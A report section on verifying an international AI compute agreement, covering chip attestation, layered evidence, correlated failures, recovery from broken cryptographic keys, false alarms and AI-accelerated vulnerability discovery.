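The wrong signing rule can make an off-switch easier to misuse. Suppose A's chips run only while a licence is in force, and all three key holders must sign each renewal. Any one of them can shut down the data centre by not signing, and there is a 14.3 per cent chance that a lost share will shut it down by accident. If the chips instead ran until all three holders signed an order to stop, the chance of a corrupt order would be 0.0125 per cent. But A could block the order by disconnecting the network, so designers prefer licences that expire.

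## Combining independent checks and recovering after a break

Splitting keys between rival blocs makes the keys harder to misuse, but it doesn't help if A finds a flaw in its chips and extracts their secrets. A could then sign false reports without asking any key holder. The joint body would also need evidence from other sources, so that A would have to falsify several kinds of record and keep them consistent.

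### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six such sources, which they call layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods and, once fully built, could check a whole agreement on its own.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Untrusted suppliers; flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
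| Network taps | Separate devices copy traffic between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Separate devices measure power use, and trusted computers re-run samples of work | Imprecise readings; unfinished methods of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
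| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other members can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The joint body could use the other three sooner because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. The report also lists 15 weaker methods, such as satellite images and financial audits. Although A could evade these, other people might notice the effort. For example, to hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, A might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this, and an employee might reveal the project.

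The joint body must confirm that A's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that the declared data centres do nothing else, and that A has no hidden data centres. A needs to defeat only the weakest of these four checks. If the joint body would catch 99 per cent of false declarations but only half of hidden data centres, A would build a hidden data centre. The chance of catching it would stay at 50 per cent however much the joint body spent on checking declarations.

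The layers that depend on people are useful because large AI projects employ many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If 287 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent (1 − 0.99^287). With only 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. A would choose those 30 carefully, and will need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of their work. To encourage reports, Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations, arranging regular meetings with inspectors and offering rewards.

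Human sources also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because A would need people to find flaws in chips, open servers or alter designs, and those people could become sources. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a factory would normally know about a change to a chip's design.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of violations. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same violation only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a cause that disables both checks at once. That cause alone hides 2 per cent of violations. Each check misses another 8 per cent for its own reasons, and those misses sometimes coincide. Together the checks miss about 2.6 per cent:

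0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)^2 = 0.0264.

A third check with the same weakness would reduce this only to 2.05 per cent, and adding more such checks could never bring it below 2 per cent. A third check that also missed 10 per cent of violations but shared no weakness with the others would reduce it to 0.26 per cent. The joint body should therefore look for different kinds of evidence before adding more of the same kind. This arithmetic also assumes that misses happen by chance, whereas A would deliberately look for a weakness that the checks share.

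| Shared cause | Evidence that could fail together | Evidence that would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | Attestation, meters on the chip, replies to location checks | Other makers' power sensors and network taps; inspections |
| One firmware base | Every device that uses the code, whatever its brand | Devices with separately written code |
| One key authority | Signed reports from both chips and sensors | Counts of chips; the electricity supplier's records |
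| One host government | Seals, cameras, interviews, whistleblower reports | Satellite images, foreign intelligence, the vendor's sales records |

PKfail was the second kind of failure, because several computer makers used sample firmware from the same supplier. The third kind would be an easy mistake to make, because having one authority certify every chip, sensor and tap would be convenient. Anyone who stole that authority's key could then forge evidence from all of them.

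The six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" are less so when the host is a state. A security service that frightens off whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview, and most of the equipment for all three technical layers would be in A's buildings. The six layers might therefore protect only as well as three or four fully independent ones.

### Recovering from a broken root of trust

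Suppose researchers discover in June that software can extract the attestation keys from the accelerator model that A uses. Baker and colleagues list the main options: install a software fix, revoke keys, stop using the faulty hardware or rely on other evidence. No treaty has had to recover from such a break, so the sequence below is inferred from those options and past failures.

The first decision is whom to tell. Researchers usually inform the vendor and give it time to prepare a fix, as Roche did with Infineon. Under a treaty, that delay would leave the joint body relying on reports that the vendor, and perhaps its government, knew could be false. But if the researchers told every member how the attack worked, any of them could use it. They could instead give the details to a small technical team from both blocs, while the joint body told members only that it no longer fully trusted that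 model's reports.

Revoking every key would also cut off reports from honest members' chips, so the joint body might do better to keep collecting the reports but treat them as unsigned claims until it had other evidence.

It would also have to reconsider old reports. The flaw has existed since the factory made the chips, so A might have found it years before the researchers did. A transparency log would help somewhat, because a key stolen in June could not have signed a report that the log recorded in March. Reports that matched independent power readings or a successful re-run would still be good evidence, but those that depended on attestation alone would become doubtful.

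Inspectors and external sensors would have to fill the gap quickly. A 30-day gap would be long enough for about a quarter of a 116-day forbidden run. Training can stop and resume from a saved copy, so A could finish the run over four such gaps, even if they were years apart. The joint body should therefore have its other sensors in place, and inspectors ready to travel, before anything breaks. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case it could demand that A switch off its AI data centres during an investigation, though this could be very expensive for A.

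Once a repair is ready, the chips need new keys. A chip cannot use its old key to authenticate the new one, because a thief with a copy of the old key could use it to authenticate a fake. Inspectors from both sides would have to watch each chip create its new key. At 50 servers a day, registering the site's 1,250 servers would take 25 days.

New keys would not help if the flaw were in the chip's permanent circuits. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing A's 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. It would probably be cheaper to fit external sensors and stop relying on the chips' own reports.

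### Who may declare a break

The vendor should not decide alone whether its product is broken, because it has a commercial reason to play down the problem. A rival state might exaggerate a flaw to discredit evidence it dislikes, and A might announce one in its own chips to escape monitoring. An agreement could discourage A from doing this by requiring extra inspections after every declared break.

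The joint body would also need a way to deal with rumours. For two weeks in November 2026, people speculated online that an AI company had broken RSA, a method that protects much of the internet. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Elon Musk repeated the rumour and that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts, had a page on its website for a statement it had not yet published, and the page encouraged more speculation.

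The rumour was false. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and none of them broke RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one described how a future quantum computer might attack two newer standards, and the other three supported the security of that type of encryption. Anthropic took care to show its results to the panel and the US government before publication, but the public had no reliable information in the meantime. A treaty's panel could avoid some of the confusion by quickly announcing which systems were not affected.

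Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". According to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses, but the companies would not say which methods were affected.

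Secrecy gives everyone time to make repairs, but it would cause serious problems in a treaty. If B's companies told B's government about a weakness in the signatures on A's chips, A would have no way to know whether B could forge them. Members would probably have to agree beforehand to share such discoveries with a panel that included experts from both blocs.

### Faults, violations and false alarms

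Equipment also fails for innocent reasons. If 200 of A's accelerators stop reporting, the joint body can check whether the site's power use has fallen by about 2 per cent, as it should if they are off. If the same model fails in several countries that week, a bad update is more likely than cheating. Inspectors could also consider whether A reported the problem first and let them in promptly.

A violation may also come from a company that has deceived its own government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them before an international inspector does. Failing to report a violation would then suggest complicity. This gives governments a strong reason to look for violations, but it could be unfair to a government that honestly missed one.

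False accusations can do lasting damage. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before a search in Saudi Arabia, with American experts present, found no such ingredients. Washington refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence. The incident still causes resentment in China.

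Adding layers produces more false alarms. Suppose each of the six layers has a 5 per cent chance each year of raising a false alarm about an honest state and a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real violation. If the layers are independent, an honest state will face at least one false alarm in 26 per cent of years (1 − 0.95^6). The joint body could require alarms from at least two layers before acting. It would then act on false alarms in only 3 per cent of years, but its chance of missing a real violation would rise from 1.6 to 11 per cent.

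Suppose the chance that A is cheating in a given year is 2 per cent. If the joint body knew only that one layer had raised an alarm, the chance would rise to 17 per cent. If it knew that two independent layers had raised alarms, the chance would rise to 67 per cent.

The joint body could therefore respond to a single alarm by asking questions, and make accusations only when it had stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues describe steps that start with a request for clarification and a closer inspection of the suspicious site. If these did not settle the matter, inspectors could ask for access that the agreement would normally forbid, or for a temporary shutdown. Members might also impose a partial penalty without certain proof, so that a state could not split a large violation into small, ambiguous ones. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could discuss the early questions in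 private.

### AI and the race between attack and repair

AI is making software flaws much easier to find. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current discoveries to AI.

By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited only 442 of the year's vulnerabilities to Anthropic's Glasswing programme. Cornelißen adds that many other researchers and companies search code with AI tools.

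A flaw can become public before it is fully repaired. When researchers published Mior in November, AMD had not yet delivered part of the repair to server makers. It planned to do so in December, and server owners would then have to install it.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of known vulnerabilities, and that share has been stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a figure of about 1 per cent in July for flaws discovered by AI. But if the number of known flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. These statistics would also leave out the attacks that matter most to a treaty, because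 a state that secretly attacked its own chips would have no reason to report it.

The joint body and every member could use AI to search the joint body's reporting software for flaws before each release. AI might also make it easier to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. This helps most with small programs that the joint body can update. If AI finds a flaw in the permanent code of chips that A has already installed, A can exploit that flaw for as long as the joint body relies on those chips.

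### Cryptography in long-lived chips

The mathematics behind a signature can become insecure even if the chip works as designed. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys and to calculate the private keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Experts had long advised against 1,024-bit keys, but some old equipment can't use anything else. If a chip checks firmware with such a key stored in permanent memory, the chip's owner can't replace the key when forgery becomes affordable.

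Newer methods can fail too. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes HAWK, a signature method meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic model, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. This cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The designers withdrew HAWK from the US standards process.

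The current changes already affect the kind of cryptography that monitoring would use. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common type of ECDSA. Intel's attestation system also uses P-256. The US National Security Agency has warned that buying equipment without protection against quantum computers could lead to "costly hardware replacement". US rules require the government's most important systems to use quantum-resistant signatures by 2031. On Ansari's timetable, monitoring features in AI chips would not become widespread until sometime between 2031 and 2034, so designers starting now should already be using quantum-resistant methods.

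Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that an organisation's ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than its faith in any one algorithm. Under a treaty, both blocs should have to approve a change of algorithm, as with any other update. Chips could also sign each report with two methods based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. One method could rely only on hashes, which the joint body's logs already depend on.

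### Starting before the tools are ready

Some researchers think verification could begin with inspectors and existing technology. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of their work says inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. An early start would also give inspectors experience and show engineers which problems to solve first.

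The main objection is that monitoring may be worse than none if a state can evade it, because other members may become less vigilant. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons in other buildings there. MIRI concedes that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker and that indirect methods, such as classifying work by its power use, are hard to make reliable against cheating.

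The objection is strongest when members would take large risks because of a clean report, such as halting their own most advanced projects. It is weaker for a modest agreement, as long as the joint body publishes an estimate of how large a violation it could miss and members keep collecting their own intelligence. Early agreements could also choose rules that are simpler to check. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips a country owns would not require inspectors to know what the chips are doing. Inspectors would still have to find hidden data centres, the kind of violation they missed at Tuwaitha.
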